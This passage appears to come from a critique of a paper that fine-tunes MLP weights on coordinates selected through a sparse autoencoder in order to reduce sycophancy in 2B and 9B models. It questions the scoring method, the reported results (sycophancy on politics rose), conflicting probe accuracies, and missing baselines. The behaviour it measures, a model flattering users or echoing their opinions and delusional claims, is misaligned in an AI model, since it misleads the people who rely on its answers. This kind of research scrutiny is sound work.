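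5. Fine-tune the model, changing only the MLP weights attached to those coordinates.

The paper selects hidden-state coordinates, though it describes them as about 3 per cent of the MLP neurons. Its scores have the same length as the MLP block's input, and it unfreezes the weights that read from or write to particular entries of that vector. There is less reason to think that a single coordinate has its own meaning than that a single MLP neuron does.

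Step 3 also undoes much of the separation that the autoencoder provided. The score of coordinate $i$ is

$$s_i = \Big|\sum_f w_f\, d_{f,i}\Big|$$

Suppose two features have weights of 1 and −1 and directions (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8). Both directions include the first coordinate, but it scores 0 because the two contributions cancel. The second coordinate scores 1.6.

For comparison, the paper made another selection from the weights of a probe trained directly on the hidden states, and its highest-ranked coordinates were very different. The table shows how often each model preferred the sycophantic answer on three sets of questions:

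| Model and questions | Before fine-tuning | Selected by hidden-state probe | Selected through autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2B, language research | 91.3% | 50.3% | 50.0% |
| 2B, politics | 50.2% | 86.4% | 79.6% |
| 2B, philosophy | 90.4% | 54.0% | 50.2% |
| 9B, language research | 98.6% | 79.9% | 83.4% |
| 9B, politics | 74.2% | 92.2% | 86.1% |
| 9B, philosophy | 98.7% | 69.6% | 60.8% |

Fine-tuning reduced sycophancy on two sets but increased it on politics, although the paper's text reports a decrease there too. Some of the smaller model's results are close to 50 per cent, the rate expected from choosing randomly between two answers. Neither selection was consistently better. In the 9B model, the hidden-state probe also did better on tests of mirroring the user's opinion and accepting delusional claims.

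The reported probe accuracies also conflict. In one place the hidden-state probe reaches 100 per cent and the autoencoder probe 93 to 100 per cent, while in another they reach about 60 and 80 per cent. More importantly, the paper doesn't fine-tune the same number of random coordinates, or coordinates ranked by mean difference, for comparison. The changes in sycophancy could therefore come mostly from the training examples rather than the choice of coordinates.
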